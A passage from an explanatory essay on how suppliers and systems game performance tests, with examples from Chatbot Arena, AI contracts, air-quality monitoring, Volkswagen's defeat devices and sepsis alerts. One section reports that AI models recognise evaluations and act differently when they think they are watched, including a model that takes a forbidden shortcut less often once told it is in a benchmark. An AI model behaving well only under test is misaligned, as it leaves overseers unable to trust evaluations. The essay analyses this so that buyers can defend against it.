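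LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the count. It says the testing policy has been public since March 2024, any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere itself had nine pre-release models tested in 2025. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a provider gains by choosing among variants.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different candidates for the final version of a larger model. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

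LMArena correctly objects that the margins of error on the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary statistical noise. But a provider can exploit that noise by entering many copies and keeping the highest score.

### The arithmetic of choosing the best

Suppose a provider enters N equally good variants, and each score contains an independent random error with the same standard deviation. The errors cancel on average, but the highest score belongs to the variant with the most favorable error, and the expected size of that error grows with N. For 27 variants and normally distributed errors, it is 2.0 standard deviations.

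The margin of error in Cohere's trial was roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The last column of the table shows the same arithmetic for the invoice system from the opening example, with a true accuracy of 88%, a 90% target and a fresh sample of 500 invoices for each variant. The standard deviation for that system is about 1.5 percentage points.

| Equally good variants | Expected luck of the best, in standard deviations | Arena points gained | Expected top score on 500 invoices |
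|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 88.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 89.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 90.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 90.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 91.3% |

A single system with 88% accuracy would pass the 90% test about 9% of the time. With 27 variants, at least one would pass about 93% of the time. The increase is smaller if every variant is tested on the same 500 invoices, because similar variants tend to fail on the same ones.

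Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are hard to use. The paper's summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the body gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena points out that the result depends on the spread the team chose to assume. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. That estimate implies a standard deviation of about five points, less than half that in Cohere's trial. Since more votes reduce error, LMArena's estimate and the trial are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests.

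Variants are rarely equal in practice, so part of the gain is usually real. If the variants' true strengths vary as much as the random error does, the best of 27 will score about 31 points above the average variant, half from being better and half from luck. LMArena says helping providers find their best model is good, which is a fair point about the half that comes from being better. But "better" here means better at winning votes on the Arena, which may be no help to a buyer who needs to sort invoices.

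A 22-point gain from luck probably can't explain a fall from second place to 32nd, since a 38-point gap in Cohere's trial spanned only nine intervening models. The customisation that LMArena described is a likelier explanation.

### Four routes to a good score

A supplier can pick the luckiest variant without changing any model. It can also train on the test items or similar ones, or supply a different configuration for the test. Each method needs a different defence.

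Training a model on the test items themselves is called test-set contamination. It can be deliberate, or it can happen by accident when a published test appears in the web pages used for training. Chatbot Arena's users write new prompts every day, which should keep it fairly safe, but some prompts repeat. Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere had received through the Arena and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A provider that trained on December's prompts would therefore have trained on some of January's test, though the finding doesn't show that any provider did so.

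Singh and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on similar items. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model with the same budget, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Arena contests. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, did not improve with Arena data (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

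LMArena objects that an AI model rather than human voters judged those comparisons, so they don't establish a gain of that size on the Arena itself. The objection is fair, but for a buyer, a fixed set of 500 cases with an automatic grader is closer to a typical acceptance test than a public vote is.

Meta supplied a different configuration from the one tested, and this also happens when the model stays the same. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) describes a case involving SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair bugs in real software. OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model than an outside researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, got when he ran the test. Reiter says OpenAI had altered the set-up in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but that made comparison with other systems meaningless. Better instructions, more tools, more attempts and more computing time per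 task can all raise a score, and a customer may not get these advantages.

### Why paying for the score can make the product worse

Economists had worked out the incentive long before anyone sold language models. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Applied to an AI supplier, their argument has four premises:

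- The buyer values two kinds of work but can measure only one of them well.
- The supplier decides how to divide its effort, and the buyer can't see the division.
- The two tasks compete for the same resources, so more work on one makes work on the other more costly.
- The supplier would do some of both without a bonus, perhaps to protect its reputation, but it moves effort towards whatever pays better.

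A bonus for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the loss there is large enough, the buyer does better with a flat fee.

Suppose a supplier has 100 engineer-hours a month to split between two tasks on the invoice system: improving how it handles the kinds of invoice in Test Set A, and improving how it handles unusual invoices that the set leaves out. The monthly value of each task to the buyer, in thousands of dollars, is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Without a bonus, the supplier cares equally about both tasks and spends 50 hours on each. The buyer gets about $7,100 from each task, or about $14,100 in all.

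Now a bonus triples the supplier's reward for work on Test Set A. If t is the number of hours spent on the set, the supplier maximises 3√t + √(100 − t) by choosing t = 90. The test set work is then worth $9,500 and the rest $3,200. The total falls to about $12,600, so the buyer loses about $1,500 a month before paying any bonus, even though the measured result improves by a third.

George Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, reached a similar result in a different way. In his model, a worker signs a contract and then learns when extra effort would raise the measure and when it would create value for the employer. Pay tied to the measure makes the worker try hardest when effort raises the measure. Baker concludes that the bonus should be weaker the less closely these two effects are correlated. A measure can therefore be right on average and still be a poor basis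 for pay, if the supplier can tell when it is wrong.

The argument fails if the bonus leads the supplier to hire more people for the test set without cutting the other 50 hours, because both kinds of work are then at least as good as before. It also fails if work on the test set helps enough with the unusual invoices. Suppose that every two hours on Test Set A help the unusual invoices as much as one hour spent on them directly. The supplier can then put all 100 hours into the test set, and the unusual invoices are handled as well as they were with 50 hours of their own. The buyer gets $17,100. A buyer should try to create this situation by making the test as much like the real work as possible.

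The Cohere experiment falls somewhere between these cases. Arena data replaced other training data within a fixed budget, as the third premise requires, but the exam score fell by only 0.6 points with the largest amount of Arena data and 2.1 points with the middle amount. A customer of that model would lose little from the diverted effort, but could lose much more by assuming that the ArenaHard score was relevant to the customer's own work.

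### Secret sets, fresh cases and the production version

A buyer can prevent the supplier from training on the test cases by keeping them secret. With a hosted service, the secret may last for only one round, because the buyer has to send the cases to the supplier's computers to get answers. The Arena has the same problem. Singh and colleagues note that providers serving their models through their own interface can collect every prompt those models receive. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep test cases or train on them, but the buyer would struggle to detect a breach, so it is safer to use new cases in each round.

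Keeping the test items secret also doesn't stop a supplier from submitting several variants and choosing the best, since the supplier only needs to see the scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. Choosing the best of three equally good variants would add an expected 0.85 standard deviations to the score, instead of 2.0. A contract could do the same by limiting the number of attempts and requiring the supplier to report all of them.

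Testing on fresh cases removes the effect of luck more completely. After the dispute, LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. A buyer can similarly let the supplier choose its variant on one sample, then score that variant on another. The 88% system whose best of 27 scores averaged 90.9% would average 88% on the second sample and would usually fail.

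The source of the fresh cases matters a great deal. Arena users are strangers with their own interests. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A supplier that trains on prompts like these gets better at pleasing Arena users. If the cases are instead a random sample of the buyer's own recent invoices, training on similar ones is what the buyer wants. The drawback is the cost of labelling every new sample.

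To catch a substitution like the one with Llama 4, the buyer has to test the production configuration, meaning the same model version, instructions, tools, settings and human help that it will get in ordinary use. Keeping the test secret or fresh would not have caught it. The contract should list each part of the configuration. Better still, the buyer can run the test through an ordinary customer account, so that the supplier has no separate test system to prepare. LMArena did something similar when it added the public version of Maverick to its board.

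### When the model recognises the test

Even a fresh, secret test of the production version relies on the system behaving the same way in the test as it does at work. Some diesel cars had software designed to make them behave differently in tests. A language model can do this without anyone programming it to, because it can often infer from its input that the situation is artificial.

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, published a post titled *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The institute's work also suggests a problem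 for anyone who relies on tests. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

There is also some evidence, though it is thin, that models act on their beliefs about whether they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

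The author calls the result, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative, and both conditions were artificial. But if the pattern holds, Fable 5.2 would meet a contract limit of shortcuts in at most 10% of test runs only when it was clear that it was being tested.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether models respect warnings, with real cases drawn from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

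Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the purpose of the evaluation changed the results, and a correct statement of the purpose moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The error therefore depends on what the model treats as the test's purpose, so a buyer can't correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

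Developers don't always measure the error either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much behaviour changed or in which direction.

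All of this evidence concerns conduct, such as heeding a warning or refusing a shortcut. It probably matters little for a system that categorizes invoices one at a time, because such a system has few ways to behave differently in a test. It matters more for an agent that works for hours and decides how carefully to check its results.

More realistic tests help only for a while. Gonzales reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of models is better at recognizing tests, and even a simulation built from real conversations can be recognized if its simulated tools return inconsistent answers. A buyer can avoid the problem by scoring a random sample of last month's finished jobs instead of staging a test, as in the longer version of the invoice clause. The model may still have behaved as if it were being tested during those jobs, but the score measures the work the buyer received.

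## Behaviour on unmeasured days: air monitors, diesel cars and job training

People also behave differently when they know how or when someone will measure them, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence on AI models. The best evidence comes from US regulators and public agencies that measured in ways or on dates people knew in advance.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires every county to keep the fine particles in its air below a national limit. Many monitoring stations collect the particles on a filter, which someone has to fetch and take to a laboratory. The agency estimated in 1993 that a station cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran every sixth day. It lets many stations run every sixth day, and it publishes the sampling dates for the whole year in advance.

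Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate pollution on the other five days. A NASA instrument estimates the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight, whether or not the station below is running. Zou compared its readings around 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was flat across the six-day cycle except on the monitored day, when it was 1.6% lower, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

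Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day calendar, so it is hard to think of another cause. Zou also checked three situations in which nobody had a reason to clean up for the monitor:

- Around stations that ran every day, there was no gap.
- More than 800 stations mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. There was no gap there either.
- When 490 of the six-day stations closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared, because the air got dirtier on what had been the monitored days.

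The gap varied widely around this average. It was over 7% when the previous month's particle level had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and there was no gap when the level was far below that limit. If a county kept up a 7% gap all year, and ground-level pollution moved in proportion, its monitor could show 14.8, which is within the limit, while the true average was about 15.7.

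The study's main weakness is that the satellite doesn't measure quite what the monitors do, because it measures the whole column of air, once a day at about 10:30 in the morning. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but it is very unlikely to create a six-day cycle. The satellite data also can't show who cut pollution. Zou suspects that local governments helped, since they face penalties if a county breaks the limit and they see the recent readings. They were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less, on monitored days. But that increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings probably explain only a small part of the gap.

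### Job-training agencies that chose the date

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US programme of the 1980s and 1990s, agencies that trained unemployed people received extra funding if enough trainees had jobs on the day they formally left the programme. Unlike the counties in Zou's study, the agencies could choose when they were measured, because they could set that day anywhere in the 90 days after training ended.

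An agency that wanted a high score would immediately sign out any trainee who had a job and keep the others enrolled until they found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether agencies did this, using data from 1987 to 1989. Their later chapter in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), reports that 58.3% of trainees had jobs on their exit dates, compared with 47.0% on the day their training ended.

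The agencies could gain those 11.3 percentage points without lying, because the extra trainees had jobs when they left. But about a quarter of those with jobs at exit were no longer in the same job three months later. If an agency can choose a favourable day to measure each person, the score is a poor measure of how long the work lasts.

The agencies also faced a yearly deadline. As it approached, each had some trainees who had finished but not found work, and it could sign them out this year or next. Suppose the standard is 60%, and 66 of the 100 trainees signed out so far had jobs. The agency can sign out ten unemployed trainees and still meet the standard, with 66 out of 110. If only 55 of the 100 had jobs, the agency will miss the standard anyway, so it should sign out everyone who is waiting to keep them out of next year's count. Courty and Marschke found that agencies did sign out unemployed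 trainees sooner at the end of the year if they were well above or well below the standard.

This went beyond bookkeeping, because agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less in later earnings. Earnings gains were lower at the agencies that timed exits most actively. That last comparison is the weak point of the study, since badly run agencies might both time exits and train people poorly. The evidence on timing itself is more convincing, because the timing matches the details of the rules so closely.

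An agency that takes its own measurements can also skip some. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for air monitors that local governments had switched off when they expected bad air. Mu and colleagues found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

### Cars that recognised the laboratory

US regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised this sequence. The company therefore didn't need to know the test date. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted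 up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen improved the software while it was in use. Its engineers suspected that too much driving in test mode was damaging parts of the exhaust system, so in 2014 they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test. They also added a check on the angle of the steering wheel to make the detection more reliable.

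Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions outside the laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens.

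The same two cars passed in the laboratory, where the second emitted 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. On a long drive between California and Washington State, it averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, 16 times its laboratory result.

Three cars is a very small sample, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to those three. A gap between road and laboratory emissions also doesn't prove cheating. The third car mostly met the limit on the road but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly rural routes, and the second car met it when cruising on flat motorway. Volkswagen exploited this kind of ambiguity, giving regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months before it admitted what the software did.

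### What a surprise inspection would fix

Unannounced dates would deal with the problem in Zou's study, because a county would have to keep its air clean every day. Zou points out that this is awkward when staff must prepare and collect filters, and that a secret calendar might leak. Monitoring more often seemed to help. At stations that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou still found signs of a response at some of them.

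More frequent inspections don't help everywhere, though. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on enforcing a ban on hake sales, in which vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when inspectors came frequently and predictably as under any other arrangement. Frequent visits made the schedule easier to learn, and hiding fish presumably takes much less effort than cleaning a county's air.

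The remedy for the training agencies was to give them less control over when a result counted. In the early 1990s the Department of Labor began to measure employment three months after people left training, and a later programme used six months. Some agencies then seem to have offered short-term help, such as transport allowances, to keep people in work until the new date.

Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test on any day, so a surprise visit to the company's laboratory would have found nothing. Detection worked when the software could not distinguish the measurement from ordinary driving. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency added screening for such software to its checks in September 2015, and the settlement required the company to test its cars on the road with portable equipment.

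An AI contract can be vulnerable to all of these problems at once, which is another reason to score a random sample of live work, as the longer invoice clause requires.

### How often the buyer has to look

Suppose the supplier of the invoice system can save $10,000 a month by switching to a cheaper model that breaks the accuracy promise, and pays a penalty of $40,000 if the buyer catches it. Let s be the monthly saving, F the penalty and p the chance of being caught in a given month. A supplier that cares only about money gains nothing from the switch if

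p × F ≥ s

Here p must be at least 10,000 / 40,000, or 25%. At 20%, the expected penalty is $8,000, so the supplier gains $2,000 a month by cheating. At 30%, it loses $2,000 a month. The threshold is the same if the supplier cheats until it is caught and pays once, because at 25% it takes four months on average to be caught, and the savings over that time equal the $40,000 penalty. This reasoning about penalties goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

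The formula shows why small service credits are a problem:

| Penalty when caught | Monthly chance of detection needed to deter a $10,000 saving |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% |
| $40,000 | 25% |
| $20,000 | 50% |
| $10,000 | 100% |
| $2,000 | No chance is high enough |

The last row is a 10% credit on a monthly fee of $20,000. That credit alone can't deter the switch, even if the buyer checks every invoice. Under a rule like New York's, one bad month a quarter carries no penalty.

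The supplier may also lose the customer. If being caught ends a contract that would have earned the supplier another $60,000, the total penalty is $62,000 and the required chance of being caught falls to about 16%. So a contract with tiny credits can still work if the buyer is free to leave and willing to do it.

Even a very large penalty may not deter a supplier that doesn't expect to be caught. Volkswagen's US penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 a car. If cheating was worth $1,000 a car, a 3% chance of paying that sum should have deterred it. The company presumably thought the chance was lower, or didn't foresee how much it would have to pay.

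An inspection also has to distinguish good work from bad. On the opening example's test of 200 invoices, an honest supplier's system with 92% accuracy fails about 12% of the time, and a cheap one with 88% accuracy fails about 77% of the time. Switching to the cheap system adds only 65 percentage points to the chance of failing, so the buyer has to inspect in about 38% of months instead of 25%. The honest supplier would also pay about $1,800 a month in undeserved penalties, which it would probably add to its price. With 2,000 invoices per test, both problems almost disappear, and inspecting in 25% of months is enough again.

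The chance of detection has to be high enough in every month, not just on average. If a reliable inspection takes place every January, May and September, the supplier can use the cheap model in the other nine months and save $90,000 a year. If the buyer instead inspects at random, with a 25% chance each month, it still averages three inspections a year, but the supplier could be caught in any month.

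Each draw should be independent, because if the contract promises exactly three surprise inspections a year and all three happen by June, the supplier can relax for the rest of the year. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls a plan without this flaw "memoryless", meaning that past inspections give no clue to when the next will come. The drawback is that the number of inspections varies from year to year, and about one year in thirty would have none.

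### Applying this to AI suppliers

A buyer of AI has a large advantage over an air regulator, who cannot go back and measure the air on a day that was not monitored. The buyer can keep every invoice and every answer, and choose the sample after the month is over, when it is too late for the supplier to improve the work. The buyer can also afford to check every month, since the main cost is the labelling.

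In Zou's data, large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product makers, which tend to have spare capacity and can move production between days. Coal plants run around the clock and can't easily do that. The supplier of a hosted model can adjust faster than either, because it can send requests to a cheaper version within minutes, at night or for one customer, and switch back just as quickly. A test on one day of the month would probably miss this, so the sample has to cover all the hours of use.

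Even then, a monthly average lets the supplier vary accuracy within the month. A supplier with one model that is right 92% of the time and a cheaper one that is right 88% of the time could send half the invoices to each and still average 90%. That would not breach the contract, just as the training agencies broke no rule by meeting their standard exactly. A buyer who needs 90% in the last week of the quarter has to set a separate target for that week.

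Watching for changes to the model costs buyers much less than labelling invoices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token, a word or piece of a word, and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to it. The test detects changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect changes for customers with no special access. The possible changes it lists include compressing the model, replacing it with a smaller imitation and rewriting its standing instructions.

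These methods detect a change, but not whether the invoices are worse. They can also miss changes outside the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the shift may come from the tools or document search around the model, and treats monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delayed detection. An alarm is probably best used as a signal for the buyer to label an extra sample, in addition to the random ones. If the buyer labelled only after an alarm, a supplier that learned to avoid triggering it would never be inspected.

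## Loss of accuracy after acceptance: sepsis alerts in hospitals

A system can become less accurate when the buyer's cases change, even if the supplier changes nothing. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, which record what happened to each patient and often publish how their software performed. Much of this evidence concerns software that warns staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality.

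Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the software reads a patient's record and calculates a score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

### Epic's figure and Michigan's figure

Epic's documentation listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1. Nothing in the published studies suggests that Epic guaranteed its figure in a contract, but a hospital could easily have copied it into one.

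Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
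| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so its alerts were useful to doctors in about 7% of sepsis cases.

A clause promising "90% accuracy" would be worthless here, because a program that never sent an alert would have classified 93% of patients correctly. The model classified 80% correctly.

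Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted.

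The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input, so once treatment had begun, its score could reflect the clinicians' own decision to treat. An invoice system would have the same advantage if it predicted a category after the accountant had entered it. Dutta and colleagues describe a later study in which the original model had an AUROC of 0.62. When only scores from before treatment were counted, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

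Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the useful one. If a contract had promised an AUROC of 0.76 without defining sepsis or its starting time, each side could have produced a calculation in its favor.

Epic replied that the study didn't account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more sepsis, and the model was already missing two-thirds of cases. The threshold can't explain the low AUROC either, because the AUROC covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger if tuning includes retraining the model on the hospital's own patients, which Epic did next.

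### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on data from their own past patients. In Epic's tests at three sites, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues then measured it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that were using it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

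| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures proved fairly accurate this time. But 74% to 87% of alerts were still false, depending on the site. Thresholds also varied so much between sites that a hospital using another's threshold could miss far more sepsis than it expected.

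The last column shows patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left these patients out because Epic advises against using scores from that period. That is reasonable for judging the model, but a buyer should know about it because, at Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores. They applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients. Depending on the definition, there were 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases, and the AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94 respectively.

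The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A contract's accuracy guarantee is therefore much easier to meet if it counts every emergency visit than if it counts only those admissions.

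In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations were still using the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### A new hospital or the passage of time

The 2021 Michigan study measured the model at only one hospital over one period, although it is often read as evidence of decline. Epic built the original model on data from 2013 to 2015, according to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. The study's hospital, years and definition of sepsis all differed from those used to build the model, so nobody can say how much of the gap in accuracy came from the passage of time.

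There is clearer evidence that the model transferred poorly to new sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results for the first version from 11 sites and got an average AUROC of 0.65. In one study of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest results came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

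Suppliers' figures aren't always too high. Patel and colleagues found that another Epic model, which predicts when patients will deteriorate, scored an average of 0.79 at other hospitals, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

An acceptance test on the hospital's own patients should reveal a model that transfers poorly, because the model is inaccurate from the first day. The test won't detect a later decline in accuracy, and a warranty that applies only on delivery doesn't cover it.

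The best example of a measured decline comes from a different model, a score the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to about five million veterans a year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or were hospitalized fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. They estimated that this meant 18,288 more false positives.

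Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Most of the decline came when the outcomes overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic.

Other models have shown stable performance. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the second version of Epic's model, but they covered only five and a half months. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports stable AUROCs across several years for a sepsis model at two hospitals, although it scored the predictions at the end of each stay, which is easier than early warning. An annual test may therefore show no decline for years and then miss the first months of a sudden drop.

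### Three kinds of drift

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications on monitoring and distinguish data drift, label drift and concept drift. Applied to a sepsis alert, the three are:

- Different patients (data drift). The mix of ages, illnesses and test results changes, so the model sees more patients of a kind it handles badly, or fewer.
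- A different disease rate (label drift). Sepsis becomes more or less common among the hospital's patients.
- A changed link between signs and illness (concept drift). Two patients with the same readings, a few years apart, have different chances of having sepsis.

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the original Epic model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, mainly because they had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. Yet there were 43% more alerts per day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study didn't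 measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may well have been correct.

A lower disease rate makes a larger share of alerts false, even if the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it as well as before. When the original model was tested at Michigan, 6.6% of stays involved sepsis and 12% of alerts were right. If the sepsis rate halved and nothing else changed, only about 6% of alerts would be right. The model would still catch 33% of cases, and its AUROC would still be 0.63.

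The share of veterans who died or went into hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which explains most of the decline in the accuracy of the veterans' score. If the score had kept its original rates of correct and false alarms, that change alone would have cut the share of correct predictions among high scorers to about 14.9%, close to the 14.3% that Kolla and colleagues observed. A supplier could reasonably refuse to pay for such a fall. It might accept a guarantee on the share of cases caught and the share of healthy patients who trigger an alert, since a lower disease rate doesn't by itself change either.

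Concept drift is harder to excuse and to detect. Suppose a hospital starts giving antibiotics routinely before operations. An order for antibiotics used to suggest that a doctor suspected an infection, but now it often means only that surgery is planned. A model that treats the order as a warning sign will score these patients too high until someone retrains it.

In practice, the three kinds tend to occur together. The pandemic, for example, brought hospitals different patients and a new disease with some of the same signs as sepsis.

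### Why nobody notices

The hospital can't measure accuracy until it has the ground truth. For sepsis that takes days or weeks, because staff often can't be sure whether a patient had it until the stay is over. The ground truth for the veterans' score takes 90 days.

Labelling also takes a lot of time. A doctor who spent 20 minutes on each record would need almost 1,700 hours for 5,000 patients. Hospitals can have software apply a standard definition instead, but the choice of definition can more than double the number of cases, as it did in the Massachusetts figures. The definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used also requires that doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized doesn't count as a miss. Similarly, an unreported shooting doesn't count against the supplier in New York's gunshot contract.

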